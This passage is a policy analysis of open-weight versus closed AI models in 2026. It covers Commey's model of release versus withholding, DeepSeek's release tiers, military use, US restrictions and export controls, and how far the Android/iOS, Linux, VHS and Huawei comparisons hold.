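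*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses this case to show that safeguards can hinder defenders. But Commey points out that nobody compared how well different models did the work, and that closed providers could offer verified security teams an emergency mode with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready for work that the hosted ones refuse.

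Defenders need more than a capable model, because they have to check a fix, distribute it and get thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker has to find only one weakness. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. It had started taking in reports, but the announcement included no figures for how quickly the flaws were fixed.

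### DeepSeek's release rules

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which weights to release. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that a model now needs separate approvals for DeepSeek's own service and for download. Before testing a model for release, DeepSeek will remove the filters external to it, since people who download the model won't have them. DeepSeek will then rate the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

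- *L1* models are weaker than the best open-weight model already available, and go through the standard procedure.
- *L2* models match or beat the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need measures to reduce the risk and approval from an ethics committee.
- *L3* models match the leading closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if it can document a safety margin below its critical thresholds.

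The lowest tier makes sense because a model weaker than one anybody can download adds little danger. But the standard depends on what other companies have released, so if Moonshot publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next one may drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has followed its own policy.

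### When withholding a model delays the wrong people

Commey mathematically models a lab's choice between releasing and withholding an AI model. The analysis considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and defenders. If the lab withholds its model, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders look for a substitute. They might steal or distil a model, buy access through a reseller, or download a foreign one.

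Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*) and the average wait is 1/λ. In Commey's illustration, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Releasing the model raises both to 100 per cent. The gain from release is

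*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.39 to the adversaries' capability and 0.50 to the defenders'. This leads to the model's main condition. Withholding delays defenders more than adversaries exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster.

The table shows this example and two in which release helps adversaries more. All three look one year ahead.

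| Case | Adversaries' rate | Defenders' rate | Release adds to adversaries | Release adds to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries find substitutes faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| The model is five times as useful to adversaries | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

If Chinese state hackers already have a model as good as one that an American lab is withholding, a hospital in an allied country may still have no such model, because it lacks the hardware or its government forbids Chinese ones. Withholding the American model then deprives the hospital of a tool without hindering the hackers.

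That still isn't enough to justify release. Opportunistic attackers can rarely get a substitute, so they gain nearly the whole capability. The lab also can't undo a release that goes badly, and Commey counts this separately as a reason against release.

A lab can also give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. This works only if the defenders install their protection before adversaries find a substitute for the model. If defenders take two years on average to do so and adversaries take three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 per cent of the time. Under Commey's main assumptions, in which defenders need about five months, a six-month head start succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

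Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the range for each assumption. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32 per cent of cases, almost as often as publishing with safeguards.

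The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but both could download GLM-5.3 on the same day. Who benefits then depends on who can use it sooner, and nobody has measured that. Commey shows which delays a government would need to estimate before claiming that withholding a model makes people safer.

### Military use

In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the Academy of Military Science had fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on about 100,000 military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a system for intelligence work and operational decisions. Meta objected because its licence prohibited military use, but it could not stop the researchers from using the model.

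Reuters has also reported on military work with DeepSeek. In February 2025, the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco presented a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours.

These accounts come from researchers and manufacturers describing their own work, and they don't show that Chinese troops rely on such systems. *Red Lines* (2026) concludes that leading Chinese models can support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy needs and slow responses have prevented wide deployment. China's army could probably get DeepSeek's models even if the company kept the weights private. Publishing weights matters more for armies in countries without a comparable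 lab, and for Chinese use of American models.

Armed forces want to run models on isolated networks because they can't send secret documents over the internet and because an enemy may jam a unit's connection. Open weights make this easy, but a closed lab can also install its model on a classified network, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon.

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued, and early court rulings were split.

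An isolated network protects an army against a lost connection, but the dispute shows that the army is still subject to its supplier's terms. With an open-weight model under a standard open-source licence, the Pentagon would not have had to negotiate those terms. Open weights would also have removed the only limits that came from outside the government, so whether they would have been better depends on one's view of Anthropic's conditions. The Pentagon found another closed supplier within a day, so competition between suppliers gave it some of the same freedom.

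According to Commey, a national security memorandum in June required agencies to ensure that no vendor could disable or substantially change a system they needed for a mission. It also allowed them to adapt open-source models when ordinary commercial access didn't meet their needs. An open-weight model automatically satisfies the first requirement, but the Pentagon would have to accept a weaker model.

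### Promoting American models and limiting Chinese ones

The American government wants people to use American open-weight models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "leading open models founded on American values" and better access to computing power. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the DeepSeek tests. Williams (2026) writes in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

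The Energy Department has since started an open-model initiative. The department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it could provide the computing power that makes training expensive for private labs. The industry letter of July 2026 called for more federal support of this kind. In August, the administration exempted American open-weight models from its federal review of new models.

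The exemption is easier to defend as industrial policy than as a safety measure. Officials could cut off access to Fable 5 after its launch, which they can't do with downloaded weights, so a review before release is more useful for open models than for closed ones. The best argument for the exemption is that American open-weight models are weaker than the closed ones, and that comparable Chinese models are available anyway.

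Restrictions on Chinese models began with government computers. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and several states have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In Congress, the No Adversarial AI Act would extend such bans across the federal government to cover AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned all imports of Chinese AI technology, and its broad wording might have made downloading DeepSeek a crime.

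The two House committees published the results of their investigation on 20 November 2026, after obtaining documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They also examined whether American businesses must choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The committees concluded that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, but it still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

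In the report's foreword, the chairmen also compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. They think models would be even harder to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product, as Cursor did with Kimi. That difficulty is a good reason to require companies to disclose which models they use. The committees' first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models are already in use.

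A ban would protect American companies from hijacked agents and hidden flaws if the replacement models were safer. It would not stop attackers, who would keep their copies. In Commey's terms, it would slow defenders' search for substitutes but not adversaries'. Hugging Face, for instance, would have had to analyse its break-in with a different model.

*Red Lines* recommends a more limited measure, which is for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. That would help companies that have to decide quickly, but CAISI would need enough staff to do it. Its first assessment of Kimi K3 took a week and covered only cyber skills. In August, Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the Select Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department to complain that CAISI had no leader at a critical moment for Chinese AI (Khanna, 2026).

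### What export law can still reach

Export law works best before a model's weights are published, because American regulations generally exempt files that anyone can download. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a chip rule, withdrawn that May, that would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

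Blacklisting a developer has little effect on its published models. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, which limits what American companies may supply to it. American companies can still download the models Z.ai releases, which is why Hugging Face could use Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Chips are a better chokepoint, because Chinese labs need them to train the next model. American policy on them has both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of refusing them by default. In May it confirmed that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips anywhere in the world. The main change since October is the 19 November rule on chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. It may delay new models, but it does not affect copies already in use.

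The government would have to use other laws to restrict those copies inside the United States. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could try a similar ban on companies that host Chinese models or sell products built on them. This would be fairly easy to enforce against Amazon or Fireworks, but very hard against a programmer with a copy of Qwen on a laptop.

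## Where the Android and iOS comparison holds and fails

The comparison with Android and iOS describes fairly well who uses open-weight and closed models and who gets paid for them. It is a much poorer guide to who has power over the users, because Google kept control of the parts of Android that people couldn't do without, and Chinese labs have kept control of very little. The American government was able to keep Google's apps off Huawei's new phones in 2019 by adding Huawei to an export blacklist, but it can't delete Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, from a programmer's laptop.

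### Users and profit

The claim that open systems attract users and closed ones make money holds so far. Manufacturers sell more than three Android phones for every iPhone, but Apple's store collects about two-thirds of app spending. On Vercel's gateway in July 2026, open-weight models handled 36 per cent of the tokens but received less than 9 per cent of the spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI* describes a similar division in 2025, with closed models doing the more valuable tasks and open-weight ones doing large volumes of cheaper work.

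The reason is different, though. People carry one phone and use it for everything, so an iPhone owner rarely switches to Android for a slightly better camera. Companies often pay for both kinds of model and choose by task, so a closed lab keeps the expensive work only while its model does that work better. Profit is also harder to judge than revenue, because the closed labs' income has to cover the cost of training, and the spending figures don't show whether it does.

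### Partners

Samsung and Xiaomi adopted Android because they could adapt it to their own phones. Cursor and Singapore's national programme adopted Chinese models for much the same reason, so the freedom to customise attracts partners in both markets. AI developers are even freer than phone makers were, since Alibaba has no contract that forbids them to sell a rival version of Qwen.

Developers that build on open-weight models also switch sooner than phone makers that use Android. Samsung has sold Android phones for over fifteen years, while Cursor and Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI soon replaced their Chinese base models.

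Outside work on an open-weight model also improves the original less than outside work on open-source software does. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of Intel and AMD, which both write code for Linux so that it runs well on their chips. Every other Linux user gets the improvement. A company that fine-tunes Qwen on its own contracts can't contribute the result in this way, because nobody could predict what the change would do to the rest of the model. People outside China do build on Chinese models, but there is little evidence that this gives China lasting influence. Third Way and The Diplomat had expected a country to gain influence when others built on its models.

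### Lock-in

Apps discouraged people from switching between Android and iOS because developers had to rewrite each app for each system. A customer who switches AI models might have to redo prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which can take anywhere from almost no time to months.

Prompts are the easiest to move. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gave models 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, using instructions optimised for a different model. Accuracy was on average 1.4 per cent lower than each model's usual result, and about nine in ten answers stayed the same. But *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a small Qwen model all improved significantly on chess puzzles with prompts optimised for other models. A company that switches may lose what it gained by tuning its old prompt, but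 its program keeps working while it tunes a new one. Turtel's claim that there is no lock-in is nearly right for software that only sends prompts.

Agents are harder to move because they also depend on the harness that connects the model to its tools. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, ran the same models in four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but 70 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. The completion rate of the open-weight GLM-5.1 varied by less than one percentage point.

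This suggests that closed models depend more on their own developer's software, as iOS does on Apple's phones. But a small open-weight Qwen model varied by 13 points in the same test, so open weights don't guarantee that a model works equally well everywhere. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compared 66 configurations of models and harnesses, found that the best harness depended on both the model and the task. The way the harness reported errors often mattered, because models started almost all repairs themselves but could do so only if the harness's output showed what had gone wrong.

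Careful design can make switching easier. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes an agent that plays a video game and reports bugs. Its developers built it around one harness, then replaced that harness with Codex "without substantial difficulty", and the agent could still finish the whole game.

Fine-tuning can create another kind of lock-in, even when the weights are free. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a company that has already worked with one family of models can adapt that family more cheaply. The insurer in the earlier example would pay $60,000 to move to the next Qwen and $75,000 to move to Google's Gemma. If experience with Qwen cut the cost of the upgrade to $40,000, the extra cost of switching to Gemma instead would grow from $15,000 to $35,000. This should help Alibaba's Qwen most, since more developers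 have adapted it than any other family.

Evidence on whether customers switch between developers is mixed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that most of the demand for a new model doesn't come from users of competing developers' models. When Anthropic releases a new Claude, for example, few of the new model's users come from Google's Gemini. This could mean that switching is hard or that better models create new uses. Large savings can persuade a company to switch. The start-up Lindy was paying Anthropic more than the combined salaries of over two dozen employees, according to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (李, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Lindy moved to DeepSeek V4 and cut the cost of running its models to a tenth. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* expects large companies to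 move more slowly, because they have tested their systems with a particular model.

The biggest difference from phones is that an AI customer can switch models without other companies having to switch too. A bank that leaves Claude for GLM has to pay its own engineers to make the change. Huawei needed thousands of companies to rewrite their apps for its phone system, while Moonshot could sell Kimi K3 without that help. Lock-in may delay a customer's move by months, but it doesn't keep new models out of the market the way a shortage of apps kept out new phone systems.

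This could change if other companies wrote tools that worked with only one developer's models. Taboga lists chat histories, permissions and links to outside applications among the things that keep customers with American labs. Of these, the links are the most like phone apps, because other companies have to build them. But when Eddie Wu announced that Qwen would be the Android of AI, he expected models to connect to tools through interfaces such as MCP, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs. MCP is an open standard from Anthropic, so Alibaba couldn't use it to keep anyone on Qwen.

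### Control points

No Chinese lab has an equivalent of the Play Store, which let Google punish manufacturers for selling unapproved versions of Android. If Moonshot told a host to stop offering DeepSeek or lose the right to sell Kimi, the host could drop Kimi and still offer its customers DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen.

Nobel and colleagues think the original developer of an open-weight model keeps control because only it can build the next version. Nobody outside Meta could have used Llama 2's weights to build Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data. They compare this to Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser. Microsoft Edge and Brave also use Chromium, which gives Google a great deal of influence over how the web develops.

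That claim dates from October 2024, when Llama was the leading open-weight family. Meta did have sole control over Llama's future, but this gave it little power, because developers moved to Qwen when Llama fell behind. Meta now keeps its strongest model closed. Moonshot could lose developers in the same way if its next model disappoints them. A lab's control over its next model gives it power only if customers can't get a similar one elsewhere.

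Alibaba, which promises to make Qwen "the operating system of the AI era", has the best chance of copying Google's Android strategy. It could publish a basic version of each model and keep the most useful features for its own cloud, as it did with image input for Qwen3.8-Max. But customers who want image input can get it from other labs, whereas a manufacturer that lost the Play Store could not get most of its customers' apps elsewhere.

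American companies are in a stronger position. Ramakrishnan argues that when a technology becomes free, the profit moves to whatever people need alongside it. Google's free browser code strengthened its search business, and free software for managing servers helped cloud companies sell their services. For open-weight models, he expects the profit to go to computing power, distribution and applications, and to companies that test models and take responsibility for them. Nvidia and the big American cloud companies already sell much of this and hold the control points in open-weight AI, although Chinese labs pay to develop most of its leading models.

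The harness may become another control point. Ramakrishnan reports that in May 2026 an outside company's harness running Anthropic's model beat Claude Code by 21.8 points on the coding test Terminal-Bench. Eight weeks later the labs had adopted the same techniques, and only about three points separated the leaders. None of the verified leaders used an open-weight model. If the labs can copy every improvement this quickly, they could keep customers who would otherwise be willing to switch models.

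### Good enough

Android does what most phone buyers need. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, and they are good enough for sorting documents but often not for finding security flaws. Whether the quality difference is acceptable therefore depends much more on the task than it does with phones.

Whether a particular job needs a closed model also changes over time. If only the best closed model can review a certain kind of contract in January, a downloadable model may be able to do it by August. The closed labs then have to find new work that only their models can do or cut the price of the old work, whereas Apple has never had to give its best customers new reasons to buy an iPhone every eight months.

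Ramakrishnan's most likely scenario is that closed labs keep the most capable models while open-weight models take over routine work at companies. He says this forecast is failing if the UK's AI Security Institute next measures a wider gap between closed and open-weight models than the four to seven months it found in July. That is a reasonable test of technical progress, but a wider gap wouldn't matter to an insurer whose current open-weight model already sorts its letters correctly.

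### Survival

Apple could pay for iOS by selling phones and Google could pay for Android through search, so both systems survived. In AI, the closed-model developers OpenAI and Anthropic have paying customers and investors. Among open-weight developers, Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia can fund models from their other businesses, but Moonshot and Z.ai can't. Open-weight and closed models will probably both survive, though some of today's leading open-weight labs may not.

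The open-weight developers that survive need not be Chinese either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the American start-up Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. If companies like Nvidia kept paying for such models while Chinese labs released fewer, the market would look more like the phone market, where both the open and closed sides are mostly American.

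### What the six claims leave out

Android and iOS are both American, so choosing between them did not mean choosing between the United States and China. Washington could use Android against a Chinese company, as it did with Huawei, but China had no phone operating system to use in return. In AI, the leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight ones are mostly Chinese. A government that dislikes depending on one country can therefore get a strong model from the other, and both Washington and Beijing have a reason to care which it picks.

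Software updates are another difference. Google can fix a fault in the Play Store on millions of phones without asking their owners. Moonshot can't do this with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. If researchers found a serious fault in K3, Moonshot could publish corrected weights, but users would have to learn about them, download them and repeat their tests. A hospital that runs its own copy so that nobody can take the model away also has to install any fixes itself.

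Unlike a phone's operating system, a language model can also help build its successor, by writing code for it and producing examples to train it on. Some people therefore expect a lead to grow by itself. But published weights give competitors the same help. DeepSeek can run Kimi K3 on its own chips and train on the answers, without needing fake accounts or facing limits on reasoning. Google didn't face this risk with Android, because a copy of it wouldn't have helped Apple write a better iOS.

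Google was also Android's only sponsor, while open-weight AI has many. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes China's open-weight developers as a diverse group that extends well beyond DeepSeek. Having many sponsors makes users safer, because they don't depend on any one lab. It also makes it harder for a lab to earn back its costs, because it has to compete with other labs giving away equally good models, which Google didn't have to do with Android.

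Finally, few people carry two phones, but one company can send easy tasks to DeepSeek and hard ones to Claude. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that more firms were using several models, though most still used one for the bulk of their work. They think the firms using several are more likely to be trying out new models than permanently dividing their work. If dividing work becomes normal, market share will mean something different than it does for phones, because open-weight models could do 80 per cent of all tasks without OpenAI losing a customer.

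### A European bank and an American product

An open-weight model can be developed in one country and hosted, adapted or used in another. For example, a bank in Frankfurt could rent Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from an American cloud company. A company in Texas could fine-tune Qwen, also a Chinese model, to review contracts and sell the result to American businesses.

| | Android phone in Europe | Kimi K3 for the bank | Qwen in the Texan product |
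|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the free part | Google | Moonshot | Alibaba |
| Who has the customer | Google and the manufacturer | The cloud company | The Texan company |
| Who earns the money | Google and the manufacturer | Mostly the cloud company and its suppliers | The Texan company and its suppliers |
| Who could stop the service | Google or Washington, for Google's apps | The cloud company, Washington, or Moonshot through its licence | The Texan company, or Washington for some customers |

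#### The bank

Suppose the bank spends $1 million a year on Kimi K3. Moonshot can reportedly ask large hosts for up to 30 per cent of their revenue, so it would get at most $300,000. The cloud company would keep at least $700,000 and pay for chips, electricity and staff from that.

Moonshot gave its model away, as Google did with Android, but that is the only resemblance. When a bank uses the model through a cloud company, its relationship is with the cloud company. That company can accept liability, let the bank audit how it handles the bank's data, and keep the bank's files away from Moonshot.

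Washington could stop the service through the cloud company, and Beijing could do so through Moonshot's licence. European authorities could also restrict it. The Czech government restricted DeepSeek's products in its state administration in July 2025, and a broader rule could cover banks. Taboga thinks such rules should distinguish between a Chinese developer's own service and weights that a trusted company hosts locally, because the data risks are very different.

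The bank's best protection is that it can use the same weights elsewhere. It could keep a copy and sign a contract with a second host in Europe, although moving would take some work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that hosts differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors, but less in list price. The bank would have to test the second host before it needed it, but unlike Anthropic's customers in June, it wouldn't have to look for a new model. Until the bank moved, Washington would have more direct power over its Chinese model than Beijing would.

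#### The American product

The Texan company is in the same position as Amazon was with Fire OS, its version of Android, except that Alibaba has no contracts that keep the product off the market. Alibaba also can't switch the product off, and it earns nothing from it unless the Texan company rents Alibaba's cloud.

The US government could do more damage by refusing to buy the product. 李 reports that on 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and related third-party services from their systems. The order didn't cover Qwen, but Zhou describes two proposals that would. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to ban models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and any models substantially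 derived from them. Neither proposal was law in mid-October.

Washington's proposed rules are the closest parallel to Google's contracts. A company would have to keep modified Qwen out of any product it sold to the government. Google's condition was stricter, because it covered every phone a manufacturer sold. But Zhou expects that companies with federal customers may reduce their use of Chinese models generally, not only in what they sell to the government, and a small company might well prefer to maintain one version of its product.

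The Senate's wording also covers distillation. If the Texan company trained an American model on Qwen's output, the new model would contain none of Qwen's weights but could still count as a derivative. Investigators can recognise a lightly fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's, but this wouldn't reveal distillation, so the government would have to rely on the company's own records.

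### Linux, videocassettes and Huawei

#### Linux

People who want to keep open-weight models free of restrictions usually prefer the comparison with Linux, the operating system that thousands of programmers and companies maintain together. Mark Zuckerberg used this comparison to defend Llama. The industry letter of July 2026 similarly argued that early open-source software had "created a shared foundation of knowledge" for American engineers, as Ma reports. If the comparison holds, open models will be widely used without most people noticing. Ramakrishnan puts Linux at roughly 3 per cent of desktop computers but about 90 per cent of public cloud infrastructure.

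The comparison with free web-server software fits the evidence about money better than the phone comparison does. Taboga recalls that this software helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for databases and other paid products. Something similar seems to be happening in AI. The four big American labs lost much of their share of OpenRouter's traffic between January 2025 and July 2026, but use of their closed models there grew almost fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

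The comparison is misleading about how models improve. If a company stops working on Linux, others can continue from the same code. If Moonshot stopped developing Kimi, others could run and fine-tune K3 for years, but somebody would have to pay for a large training run to replace it. Leaving open-weight models unrestricted, as the letter asks, is enough to keep existing ones in use but doesn't fund new ones. The Energy Department's plan to support open models would be more useful for that.

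#### VHS and Betamax

In the videocassette comparison, a single format wins, the one that is cheap and widely available. Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank raised the comparison mainly to argue that AI would turn out differently. But people who call for spreading American open models quickly, before Chinese ones become the standard, rely on the same logic.

The speed of the change on OpenRouter in 2026 looks a little like the collapse of Betamax, but switching between AI models is easier than switching between video formats. A VHS tape didn't fit in a Betamax machine, so film studios and rental shops had good reason to support whichever format most households owned. A program can send the same request to Qwen or to Claude, so developers who moved to Chinese models in six months could move to better American ones just as quickly. This makes it less urgent to win the market early.

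#### Huawei's telecom equipment

Krejsa, Costello and Benich (2026) warn in *America Lost the 5G Race* that the United States is about to repeat its experience with Huawei's mobile networks. Krejsa worked on cyber policy for President Biden and Costello on technology security for President Trump. The three recall that many countries chose Chinese equipment because it was "good enough, cheap enough", and that much of it was already in place when the United States warned against it. They want Washington to invest in affordable open models, help alternatives such as France's Mistral and stop asking countries to choose a side. The two House committees also compared Chinese models to Huawei's equipment, but did so to argue for closer scrutiny of the Chinese models already in use.

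Krejsa and colleagues are right that price matters. Lindy chose DeepSeek because it was cheaper, which is also why many poorer countries chose Huawei. They also acknowledge that AI differs from 5G, because AI's inputs come from more suppliers and its consumers have more influence on the market. The comparison with 5G is weakest on how hard it is to switch. Chinese network equipment is slow and expensive to remove, while a company that runs Qwen on its own servers can delete it in minutes and spend some weeks testing a replacement. A late American alternative could therefore still win back many users of downloaded Chinese models.

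The comparison fits much better when a government buys a whole system. If a country's ministries ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips in a Huawei data centre, with Huawei-trained staff, they could replace the model more easily than the rest of the system. In such cases, Krejsa and colleagues have good reason to want an affordable alternative on offer before the government signs the contract.
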